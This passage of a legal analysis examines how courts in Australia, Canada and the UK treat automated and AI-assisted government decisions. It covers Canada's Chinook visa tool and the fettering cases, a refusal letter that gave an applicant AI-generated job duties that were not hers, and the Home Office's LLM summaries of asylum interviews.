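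It would be worse still if an authority could answer that challenge by saying that the unread refusal was not a decision either, so a court had nothing to review. *Pintarich* did not decide that it could. Moshinsky and Derrington found little help in the cases about which decisions courts can review, and accepted that their two elements might not apply to every legal question.

### Current guidance for Australian legislation

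Parliament can remove some of this uncertainty by providing that a computer's output counts as a named official's decision. Kerr mentioned a business names registration Act that already did something similar. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, explains the current approach in its *Instructor Guidance Note* on automated decision-making, last updated in March 2026. The note is a starting point for departments that want new legislation and is not official policy.

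OPC's definition of automated decision-making covers systems that make a decision, recommend one, comment on the law or policy, or generate a summary for the decision-maker. All of these systems must comply with administrative law, but OPC says that only a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The legislation must then make a person, identified by position or title, ultimately responsible, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own.

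OPC's examples of decisions that call for judgment include whether to grant a licence, whether someone is a fit and proper person, and whether an action is in the public interest. A department that wants a system to make such decisions should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before it asks OPC to draft the provisions. OPC also warns that Senate committees will examine whether the system could act as a "fetter on discretionary power" by inflexibly applying predetermined criteria.

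These safeguards apply mainly to systems that make decisions. If a tool writes the whole decision and an official approves it, the official is still the decision-maker, so according to OPC the department does not need express authority for the tool. Legislation also does not treat the tool's text as the official's decision, unless Parliament has provided otherwise. If the official approves the text without reading it, a court would still have to decide whether anyone had reached a conclusion, as it did with Celantano's letter.

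## Prepared refusal reasons in Canadian visa decisions

Canadian visa officers may use a program, Chinook, that offers ready-made reasons for refusing an application. They can change the wording, unlike the Australian tax officer in *Pintarich*, who could not change the wording of the letter he sent. In 2024 Canada's Federal Court rejected a claim that Chinook had fettered an officer's discretion, but it still set the refusal aside, as it has done in other cases where ready-made reasons did not address what the applicant had written.

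### A spreadsheet with ready-made reasons

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, stores applications in a database that spreads each one across several screens, which load slowly where internet connections are poor. According to IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the department piloted Chinook in 2018 and launched it in 2019 to save officers time. The tool extracts the applicant's information from the database and displays it in Microsoft Excel. Officers can choose whether to use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits.

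The department says Chinook uses no artificial intelligence, contains no decision-making algorithms and does not recommend outcomes. IRCC's later briefing, *CIMM* (2024), notes that several Federal Court decisions had linked Chinook with AI despite these statements. If the department's description is right, Chinook combines a condensed view of the file with a menu of prepared paragraphs, and the cases about it apply to AI drafts only by analogy.

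*Chinook*, by the immigration lawyer Steven Meurrens, summarises an affidavit that the department filed about the program. Officers see many of their assigned applications on a single spreadsheet and can complete administrative steps for them in batches. Justice Battista described two of the program's modules in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Module 3 arranges details such as age and marital status in columns, and officers can open the application documents while they use it. Module 4, where officers make the decision, offers prepared reasons for refusal that they can adapt to the applicant. Refusing an applicant normally takes a little more work than approving one, because the officer has to write an explanation. Prepared reasons remove most of that work, so they could make refusal easier even though the program never recommends refusal.

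When officers open Chinook, they see a message that it "does not replace reviewing documents". The message also says that the refusal notes are for general cases, and that officers should write an individual note if the prepared ones do not reflect their reasons. Like the exceptional-circumstances clause in Canada's asylum guideline, this formally preserves the officer's freedom. But it assumes that officers first decide why they would refuse and then check whether a prepared note fits. An officer who starts with the list and looks for the nearest match reverses the proper order, much as the stock sentence in *Bjornson* did.

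Officers can also type working notes into the spreadsheet, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". The final reasons go into the database, but the department deletes everything that Chinook generates each day, including these notes. The program stores no client information, which the department calls a "privacy-centric approach".

A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made overseas offices 18–30% more efficient. The department attributes this to less waiting for screens to load and says that officers review applications as thoroughly as before. *Chinook and Canadian immigration*, an article from CILA, an association of immigration lawyers, says that officers can review files and generate notes in a fraction of the time they used to need. The department's figure implies a much smaller saving, since a 30% cut would only reduce a 20-minute file to 14 minutes. But an overall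 figure cannot show whether officers saved that time on loading screens or on reading.

### The fettering argument in *Mehrara*

Fatemah Mehrara, from Iran, had studied chemical engineering and run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a master's degree in global management at Royal Roads University in Canada so that she could set up a workshop again. Her young son would come with her and her husband would stay in Iran. The visa officer was not satisfied that Mehrara would leave Canada afterwards and refused her a study permit. According to the officer's notes, travelling with the child weakened Mehrara's ties to Iran, and the course was not a logical step in her career. According to the same notes, the officer had processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

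Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and offered three pieces of evidence. The officer had not produced the program's user manuals. Her affidavit resembled one that another officer had given in a similar case. The lawyers had also calculated how much time she could have spent on the application.

Battista called the claim "speculative". He saw no reasonable connection between the missing manuals and the officer's ability to decide independently. A lawyer who helped with the affidavit might have chosen the similar wording. The time estimate rested on untested assumptions, and the department disputed it. In *Carrascalao*, by contrast, emails showed almost to the minute how much time the Australian minister had. The applicants had also filed a 1,105-page affidavit from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches these tools. Battista used the parts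 that described the technology and gave no weight to the legal argument.

On this evidence he was surely right. The applicants knew a great deal about Chinook in general, but even after cross-examining the officer, they had nothing to show that she thought she had to refuse, or that she could not give a reason that wasn't on the menu. They might have had a better case if they had compared her notes in a few dozen other refusals to see whether she used the same sentences for very different applicants.

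Mehrara still won because of gaps in the officer's reasoning. The officer had not explained why someone who takes one close relative abroad and leaves another at home has less incentive to return. The officer also doubted the "logical progression" of Mehrara's studies without addressing the study plan, which described the earlier business, why it had stopped and which skills the course would add. Battista sent Mehrara's application and her son's to a different officer.

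One passage in Battista's reasons comes closer to describing fettering than anything in the applicants' evidence. He quoted an earlier judgment that said refusing a student because a child will travel too amounts to refusing everybody who brings a relative. If officers gave that reason to every parent who applied with a child, they would be following a rule nobody had made, without asking whether each parent was likely to go home. Battista used the point only to show that the explanation was inadequate. But a claimant who could prove that officers routinely refused parents this way would have a much stronger argument than Mehrara's lawyers did.

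A claimant would also have to show that the officer had discretion to fetter. Under the work permit regulation, set out in the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an officer "shall" issue a permit to anyone who meets its requirements, including that the person will leave on time. The officer's task is therefore closer to a disability judge's finding of fact than to the open discretion in *Kanthasamy*. Canadian judges nevertheless describe visa officers as having wide discretion in assessing whether applicants will leave, and Battista rejected the fettering claim for lack of evidence and did not suggest that the officer lacked discretion.

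### Whether the officer read the file

Battista understood the applicants' main worry to be that a program which organises and summarises information makes officers more likely never to see what it leaves out. They asked the court to stop presuming, in all cases involving Chinook, that the official had considered all the evidence. Under this presumption, a challenger has to show that the official overlooked something important. Courts adopted it for efficiency, since officials would otherwise have to discuss every document in every decision.

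Battista kept the presumption but said that it should not be hard to overcome when the evidence is important. A court can compare the application with the reasons and conclude that the officer did not consider an important piece of evidence if the reasons do not address it. In *Farajollahi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026), Justice Duchesne of the Federal Court quoted a colleague's similar view that a blanket claim to have considered everything is not enough when the reasons omit evidence that directly contradicts them.

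The applicants' worry was still reasonable. The message on the screen suggests that the department foresaw officers treating the spreadsheet as a substitute for the documents. The department said in its 2022 briefing that officers review "all client-submitted information", but in 2024 it left out "all". This may have been only an edit. But the presumption assumes that officials ordinarily read what is in front of them, and a tool that makes it easy to decide without opening the documents weakens that assumption.

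Battista's method works fairly well for short stock reasons because their gaps are easy to see. A language model's draft may have no such gaps, even if the officer has read nothing else. A court that kept both the presumption and this way of rebutting it would rarely find that an officer with a good drafting tool had overlooked anything.

### When stock sentences were enough

Federal Court judges accept stock reasons in some cases and reject them in others, usually depending on what the applicant wrote. Justice Grammond has decided cases both ways. In *Rezvani Gilkolaei v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), the officer had refused a study permit in six stock sentences. The only one with much substance said that the applicant had not shown how the course would benefit her. But her study plan was just as generic. She had not described her current job or the one her employer had promised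 her, and Grammond summed up the plan as saying that she wanted to study business administration to work in business administration. He held that the officer could "respond to boilerplate with boilerplate", and upheld the refusal. The judgment does not mention Chinook.

Kimia Khosravi had worked as an oil and gas engineer and earned a business degree before moving into tourism. She wanted to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management because she intended to build a resort hotel on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer refused her application with three stock sentences, saying that she had already studied at a higher level, that the course seemed redundant and that it was not worth the cost. Justice Grammond of the Federal Court pointed out in *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) that her change of career might explain the lower level of study, and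 that guiding tourists is different from running a hotel. One sentence of explanation might have been enough to support the finding of redundancy, but the officer gave none.

Grammond thought that the officer had selected a few facts and produced reasons "by ticking boxes that correspond to those facts". He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a tool that gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application may well lead to an unreasonable decision. His warning describes narrowing well. A previous degree and a high tuition fee are common facts, so a menu is likely to have sentences for them. It will not have one for a plot of land in northern Iran, and an officer working from the menu has little reason to look for that fact.

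Sometimes the file contradicts a stock sentence. The officer who refused Parvaneh Shirazi Nezhad's application found that she had no significant family ties outside Canada, although her parents and siblings all lived in Iran. In *Shirazi Nezhad v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Diner of the Federal Court set the refusal aside and noted that the reasons appeared to come from Chinook. An officer made the same finding about Peyman Farajollahi, a plastic surgeon in Tehran whose parents lived next door to him and who had gone home after three earlier visits to Canada. The officer gave identical reasons for refusing his daughter, a fifth grader. Justice Duchesne set aside both refusals in March 2026, without mentioning Chinook.

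In other cases the prepared reasons are illogical. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA, and the officer objected that he had previously studied a different subject and had held the same job for seven years. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court called these reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after studying something else and working for a while. He also said that a sentence a court has accepted in one case may be unreasonable in another, and vice versa. The department therefore cannot have its list of prepared reasons approved once and rely on that approval in later cases.

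Applicants who challenged Chinook itself did worse. Majid Haghshenas, who planned to start a lift and escalator business, argued that artificial intelligence had produced his refusal. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the information but held that this was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to decide whether it was reasonable. The officer had identified specific weaknesses in the business plan, such as forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 with no evidence of any clients. In the Federal Court's *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Afzal Raja argued that Chinook had prevented a proper assessment of his plan for a restaurant in a small Ontario town. Justice Ahmed found no evidence of that. The officer had wrongly written that Raja was not listed as a director of his company, but had given other reasons specific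 to his plan, and Ahmed treated the mistake as minor.

Brown thought that any other approach "would elevate process over substance". Taken literally, this would leave no room for fettering, because fettering is a fault in how an official decides. It would also be hard to reconcile with the ruling in *Stemijon* on decisions based on a policy alone. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, more convincingly take *Haghshenas* to mean only that an applicant must connect the software to a particular error, not just object to it in general. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, nobody had briefed Brown on how Chinook works, which is another reason not to read too much into his remark.

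A weakness of the court's focus on reasons is that, by comparing them with the file, the court cannot detect an inattentive officer whose stock sentence happens to fit. If Rezvani Gilkolaei's officer had never opened her study plan and had clicked on the same sentence out of habit, the refusal would have looked the same and the court would have upheld it. There is no evidence that this happened.

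Justice Pentney raised a broader doubt in *Kashefi* (2024), where an officer had refused visitor visas by form letter. *Issue #140* (2024), a newsletter on administrative law, reports that he found the reasons "simply too generic" to meet the standard set by *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 judgment on how courts review official decisions. *Vavilov* calls for a "culture of justification". He accepted that officers handle many cases and that a few clear sentences can be enough, but he asked whether standard-form letters "devoid of any meaningful details" are consistent with that culture. He did not need to answer the question, and officers were still sending such refusals when Farajollahi applied.

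This may be partly because, when the court finds the reasons inadequate, it usually sends the application to a different officer, who may have the same spreadsheet and the same prepared notes. A finding that the notes themselves had fettered officers' judgment would give the department a reason to change them, which is one practical advantage of proving a fetter even for applicants who can win without it.

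### Deleted notes and identical timestamps

An applicant trying to prove a fetter would naturally look for evidence in the records of how the officer reached the decision. In *Mehrara*, the applicants complained that the court record omitted the officer's working notes. Battista held that the notes were not relevant, because they record passing thoughts and the final reasons replace them. He considered an officer's thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the reasons are good enough, and said that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to go through such notes.

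This makes sense when the complaint is about the reasons, and Battista decided the case on a mismatch between the reasons and the evidence. But it makes less sense when the complaint is about fettering, because a working note that read "child travelling, so refuse" would be some of the best evidence a claimant could have. The database duplicates everything in the spreadsheet except the notes, so they are lost once the department deletes them.

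Battista said the applicants should have asked for a court order to produce the missing material. The applicants thought this was pointless because nothing was left to produce. An earlier case, *Ocran*, was supposed to test whether the department's court records in Chinook cases were complete, but the court dismissed it in February 2022 without ruling on the question.

Battista warned, however, that daily deletion of everything the technology generates "may not reflect best practice", and that the record might be incomplete in another case. He was particularly concerned about risk indicators, which are warnings the program can display about an application. Some originate in a separate tool that scans incoming applications for patterns linked to past fraud and similar problems. Mehrara's file had no risk indicators, and her officer did not know what they were. Battista wrote that the growing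 insistence that officials justify their decisions "would be hollow" without a basic understanding of how they use their powers.

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use such tools, and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. A request could produce manuals and instructions that would help prove a general practice, but it could not recover a note the department has already deleted. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, calls the result a "black box" problem, because applicants must show how the technology affected their cases but often cannot get the information to do so.

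Imran Ilyas, who ran an educational institution in Pakistan, applied for a visitor visa to explore opening a business in Canada. An officer refused the application because the business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated", without saying why. Three entries in the database about the decision had the same timestamp, 4:47:48 pm, and Ilyas argued from this that Chinook had probably decided the case alone. In *Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Justice Thorne of the Federal Court found no evidence that it had and noted that the database gave the officer's identification number.

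Identical timestamps are weak evidence. They suggest that software saved three entries at once, which could happen whether the officer had spent half an hour or five seconds on the application. A record of when the officer opened Ilyas's documents would be far more useful. Ilyas won anyway, because Thorne could find no explanation in the notes. The government's lawyer suggested that Ilyas should have supplied an itinerary or similar documents. Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reports that in *Bista* (2026) the court likewise would not let the government's lawyer fill gaps in an officer's reasons for refusing a student from Nepal.

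The refusals discussed in the 2026 judgments still contained too little explanation. *Mehrara* was the latest case Karas and Asadi discussed in their July 2026 survey of the Chinook cases. By then, however, the department had sent at least one refusal that contained too much detail, all of which concerned the wrong job.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

Kémy Adé is a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), she was working as a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University when the department refused her permanent residence in February 2026. The refusal letter said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. It described those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting".

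*Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the Toronto Star report that broke the story in March. In a notice with the refusal, the department said that it had used generative AI to support the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Star believed this was the first refusal in which the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI. The department maintained that a human officer had decided the case. Adé's lawyer said that the software had hallucinated her job description, and wondered "how any human being could make this decision".

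Reports differ on how the mistake arose. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, says the department used a different occupation code from the one in Adé's application. If so, the tool may have described the wrong occupation instead of inventing duties. The officer should have caught either error by comparing the letter with her file. A false statement should be easier to notice than an omission, but the letter was sent with an obvious one in it.

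The notice is therefore poor evidence that anybody checked. It may be boilerplate that the department attaches to every refusal of this kind, in which case it describes only what officers are supposed to do. Or the officer may have checked that the letter was consistent, and it was, because building robot panels is not an immunologist's job. Verifying generated content has to mean comparing it with the applicant's documents. An officer who compared it only with the rest of the draft, or with a summary from the same tool, could not have found the error.

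According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the department says that officers are not allowed to use generative AI when deciding an application. It may regard a description of somebody's duties as support that comes before the decision. But in Adé's case, once the officer accepted that she wired control circuits, the conclusion that her duties did not match followed almost automatically. A tool that only summarises can therefore determine the outcome when the decision depends on a single fact in its summary.

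This is a serious failure, but it does not by itself prove fettering. Whether Adé's duties matched the work experience she claimed is a question of fact, like whether the fruit in Covilla's example is rotten, so the officer had no discretion over the answer. Even if the officer had discretion, they might have been willing to depart from the draft but failed to notice that it was wrong. Adé would not need to prove fettering to challenge the refusal. She could argue that it rested on a factual mistake and ignored the evidence about her real job, and the letter alone would overcome the presumption that the officer had considered her file.

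One letter is also weak evidence of how carefully officers check in general. One such letter would go out whether the tool made 100 mistakes like this and officers caught 99, or made a single mistake that the officer missed. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how many drafts officers had corrected. Even that figure would not prove a fetter in a discretionary case without evidence that officers treated the tool's summary as final.

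Adé's lawyer said he would "love to see what the officer saw". In *Mehrara*, Battista thought the court could do without the deleted records, partly because Chinook did not rework or characterise the applicant's evidence. The tool in Adé's case evidently did, so that reason would not apply to it. To know whether the officer had exercised any judgment, a court would need to see the generated text, the documents it was based on and any changes the officer had made.

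## AI summaries in British asylum decisions

Kémy Adé could tell that something had gone wrong because her refusal letter described somebody else's job. When a summary leaves out a fact, there is no such sign of the error, especially for someone who never sees the summary. The British Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims, and it does not tell the claimants.

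### Two tools for caseworkers

A person who claims asylum in the UK attends an interview about what they fear and why. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. The caseworker must also research conditions in the claimant's country, mainly using the Home Office's published policy notes.

The department has a tool for each task. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style assistant that answers questions by finding and summarising passages from the country notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both as aids that "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process".

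The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses "a Large Language Model". *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants AI banned from immigration decisions, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says it is the older GPT-4. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer errors than the Home Office has found.

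The government announced the rollout in April 2025 and said the technology could save "up to an hour per case", according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. The hour appears to be the sum of the average savings in two pilots, 23 minutes and 37 minutes. All asylum caseworkers had the policy search from July 2025. Open Rights Group dates the general rollout of the summaries to April 2026. That must have been late in the month, because the Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, says the summaries had not yet been rolled out generally.

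### How a summary can narrow a decision

Neither tool proposes an outcome, but asylum claims often depend on details, and a summary affects which details the caseworker knows about. The caseworker must first decide whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause them to fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. The caseworker must then decide whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant returns. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, quotes Lord Justice Sedley as saying that decision-makers must give due weight to "everything capable of having a bearing" on the claim.

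Suppose a woman says on page 31 of her transcript that police came to her cousin's shop and asked for her by name. The summary reads "claims that relatives had problems with the police". This is accurate but omits the only evidence that the police are looking for her personally. A caseworker who relies on the summary may decide that she faces no more danger than others in her town, and refuse the claim. The tool has then narrowed the facts the caseworker considered without recommending anything, even if the caseworker thought hard about every fact in the summary.

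The barristers say a model might omit such a fact because it can neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge which information matters, or miss what a speaker implies. Language models may also be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts describe poorly, which is a particular concern with asylum interviews.

A summary can also make a truthful claimant look inconsistent. If she said that "three or four" officers came and the summary records three, a later statement that mentions four may look like a change of story. The caseworker could settle this by checking the transcript, but the designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot version to keep the tool simple. The barristers suggest that an index might have worked better, such as a list of the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. An index can also have gaps, but it directs the caseworker to the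 claimant's own words.

The policy search narrows what caseworkers see in a different way, because its answer depends on their question. A caseworker who asks whether gay men face violence in a certain country may get an accurate answer that does not mention whether the police protect them. The Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full country note as well. The tool probably does give references, since users in the pilot said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, although the barristers assume that it lacks them too.

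The summarising tool works from a written prompt, which the Home Office has refused to publish on cyber security grounds. If the prompt lists the matters to extract, it could direct caseworkers' attention to those matters, much as the list of parole factors in *Pickus* directed board members' attention. Caseworkers might feel free to consider something else and still not know that the claimant had mentioned it.

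### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tested the summaries in two of its asylum decision-making units in 2024, in two eight-week phases. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them; in the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that the average review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

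In two other units, 50 caseworkers tried the policy search and 30 did not. Users saved an average of 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. Participants in both pilots recorded their own times, and the department chose the units because they were available, not because they were typical.

In the survey after the first phase, 77% of respondents said a summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often repeat. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% probably represents six caseworkers. The 5% who lacked confidence in the policy search were about two people out of 39. Both samples are too small to show much about caseworkers in general.

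Reviewers assessed the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. Similar proportions met the department's standard with and without the summaries, and none of the recorded reasons for failing concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had made decisions neither better nor worse. According to the evaluation, the figures come from a system for recording quality assessments, so Open Rights Group's barristers seem to have misread it when they thought the department had merely compared how many claims succeeded in each group. But they have a point that the department should have measured whether the tool picked out the material facts. The evaluation also does not give the number of decisions sampled.

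A more serious weakness is that technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers decided those claims in the usual way. Because caseworkers received only summaries that specialists had approved, the pilot could not show whether they would notice a bad one.

The department also looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who had never learned about the visit to the cousin's shop would sincerely have given the same answer.

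### Error rates after the rollout

Once the summaries went into general use, specialists checked only a sample of them. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, they examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at the first assessment. In a second review, they re-examined 56 summaries and failed 30, about 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group contrasts both percentages with the pilot's 9%.

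The comparison is rough because the two checks used different standards. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's explanation of the new check. A summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it two or less for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information alone.

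A summary that omitted the visit to the cousin's shop could therefore pass the current check if it was accurate and gave a reasonable idea of the case. The published failure rate may include summaries that were merely unhelpful and miss others that would narrow a decision. Illingworth reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 unexplained.

Open Rights Group stresses that the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The number may well be lower, since the rollout began late in April. If it were half the estimate, the specialists would still have checked only 0.6%.

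If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the 30 confirmed failures suggest a true failure rate of roughly 10% to 20%. The pilot's full check protected all claimants, but a sample cannot protect those whose summaries go unchecked. If 15% of 10,000 summaries are unfit for use, caseworkers could receive 1,500 bad ones, and checking 0.3% of the summaries would find four or five of them. The department depends on caseworkers to notice the rest. Its feedback inbox received seven reports in four months, although people often don't report a problem they have worked around.

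The policy search has even less supervision. Anna Turley, the asylum minister, confirmed in August 2026 that the department had stopped testing it.

Caseworkers are more likely to rely on a summary when they are under pressure. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that the core decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years, and that managers had emphasised productivity with little or no equivalent attention to quality. The summaries did not cause these problems, because his inspection ended before they went into general use, but the department has given them to caseworkers who were already under pressure to work quickly.

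It is unclear whether the tools have made decisions faster. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staff numbers or the mix of cases could explain these changes, so they do not show that the tools slowed decisions. But the 23 minutes saved in the pilot have not produced any obvious improvement across the system.

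### The barristers' case against the tools

Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson signed their opinion in February 2026, and Open Rights Group published it in March. It is an argument written for a campaign group from public information, not a ruling. *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*, a notice from Doughty Street Chambers, where Jackson practises, says the department's use of the tools is "at significant risk of being unlawful". *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing co-written by one of the group's campaigners, goes further and says the opinion concluded that the tools were "likely unlawful". The barristers were generally more careful, but they did say that failing to tell claimants about the tools was likely to be unlawful.

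They did not rely on fettering. In a footnote they wrote that caseworkers used the tools as aids, and so did not appear to be fettering their discretion, delegating the decision or giving up their independent judgment. They added that this could change depending on how caseworkers used the tools in practice.

Fettering also fits badly here because the UK must recognise anyone who meets the definition of a refugee, so the caseworker has no discretion to refuse them. The caseworker has discretion only if the claimant is not a refugee and asks to stay outside the Immigration Rules. A summary written to answer questions about persecution might leave out that the claimant has spent three years caring for a disabled sister, and using it to consider an exception could narrow that discretion. Even then, a court would more naturally find that the caseworker had overlooked a relevant consideration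 than that they had fettered their discretion, unless the office had a practice of never looking beyond the summary.

The caseworker's legal duty to consider relevant material, including the claimant's account and the country information, is central to the opinion. The barristers argue that processing by the software isn't enough. The Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* similarly held that a minister could not leave the reading to an adviser. English law generally allows more reliance on summaries, but a summary that omits a material fact, such as the police visit to the cousin's shop, would be inadequate in England too. If the summary instead gets a fact wrong, the claimant could argue that the decision rests on a material error of fact.

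The barristers also apply these principles to the decision to adopt the tools. Under English law, a public authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts (the *Tameside* duty). In their view, the Home Office had to find out how often the tools made mistakes, whether they harmed the quality of decisions, whether they treated some groups worse, and whether something simpler would have saved as much time.

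The department can answer that it ran a pilot and continued sampling afterwards. Courts usually let an authority decide how much inquiry is enough if its choice is rational, although the barristers expect more scrutiny when a wrong decision could send someone back to torture. Their case is stronger now than when they wrote the opinion, because the department has since learned that about 15% of a sample failed a second review. It would have to explain why it still gives caseworkers unchecked summaries.

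The barristers' last public law argument is that fairness requires the department to disclose the summary to the claimant, who can obtain the interview transcript but never sees the summary. The claimant is often the only person who could spot a missing fact at once. But officials have always made private notes on files, and nobody has a general right to correct them. The strength of the argument depends on how the caseworker uses the summary. A summary that only guides the caseworker through the transcript is much like a private note. But if the caseworker relies on it as the account of what the claimant said, it is evidence, and the claimant should be able to answer it.

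### Whether caseworkers read the transcript

The barristers accept that overlooked evidence is not a problem if caseworkers properly consider all the original material. The Home Office says they do. It said in a 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in Open Rights Group's opinion, that the tool did not remove "the requirement for the full interview transcript to be reviewed". In April, asylum minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that caseworkers could not use the tool to decide a claim. In October a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only helped caseworkers in "navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny.

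The barristers doubted that this account was complete, because they could not see how a summary would save time if the caseworker must study the entire transcript to check it. Illingworth notes that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were time otherwise spent reviewing the transcript, and concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that review.

That goes too far, because a summary can make a full reading quicker by telling the caseworker in advance what the claim is about. This would help most when a colleague conducted the interview or some weeks have passed. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent an average of about 49 minutes on the transcript. At 240 words a minute, that is enough to read nearly 12,000 words, so many may have read everything. But a 50-page transcript with 300 words a page would take over an hour. The average therefore cannot show whether caseworkers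 read the longest transcripts in full, and those are the ones where a summary is most tempting and could leave out the most.

The Home Office could produce better evidence. The barristers recommended software that makes caseworkers view the source material and records each step. Illingworth reports that ministers rely instead on a monthly check of whether caseworkers read all the evidence, and that this check does not cover the summaries. Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the sources. A caseworker could therefore fulfil a duty to read everything without comparing the transcript with the summary, and could carry a mistake from the summary into the decision.

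No court appears to have ruled on whether either tool is lawful. EIN reported in March that Open Rights Group expected its opinion to open the way to challenges by claimants, but people who do not know that the department used a tool in their case are unlikely to bring one. A refused claimant can also usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge decides whether they are a refugee. The woman in the example could tell the judge about her cousin's shop, and the judge would not need to find out whether the caseworker had read page 31. After a long wait, an appeal could correct the decision in her case, but it would leave the use of summaries unexamined.

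For now, an inspection may therefore reveal more than a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but has not confirmed that it will inspect the asylum tools.

### When a summary might count as an automated decision

Data protection law offers claimants a different argument, which does not depend on discretion. It gives people extra rights when an organisation makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. The Home Office would say that these rights do not apply because a caseworker signs every asylum decision, but a signature alone is not enough to exclude them.

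In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. It sent a score to a lender, which refused the applicant a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU judges were concerned that people would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

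Like that score, an asylum summary comes early in the process and may strongly influence what a human does later. But a lender can follow a low score without considering anything else, whereas a summary does not point to an outcome, so the caseworker still has to decide whether the account is credible and the danger real. *SCHUFA* would fit much better if the summary included a verdict such as "the account is inconsistent" and caseworkers nearly always refused the claims that received it. It might also fit a case like Adé's, in which one generated fact practically determined the result, although a court would have to extend the ruling from scores to descriptions.

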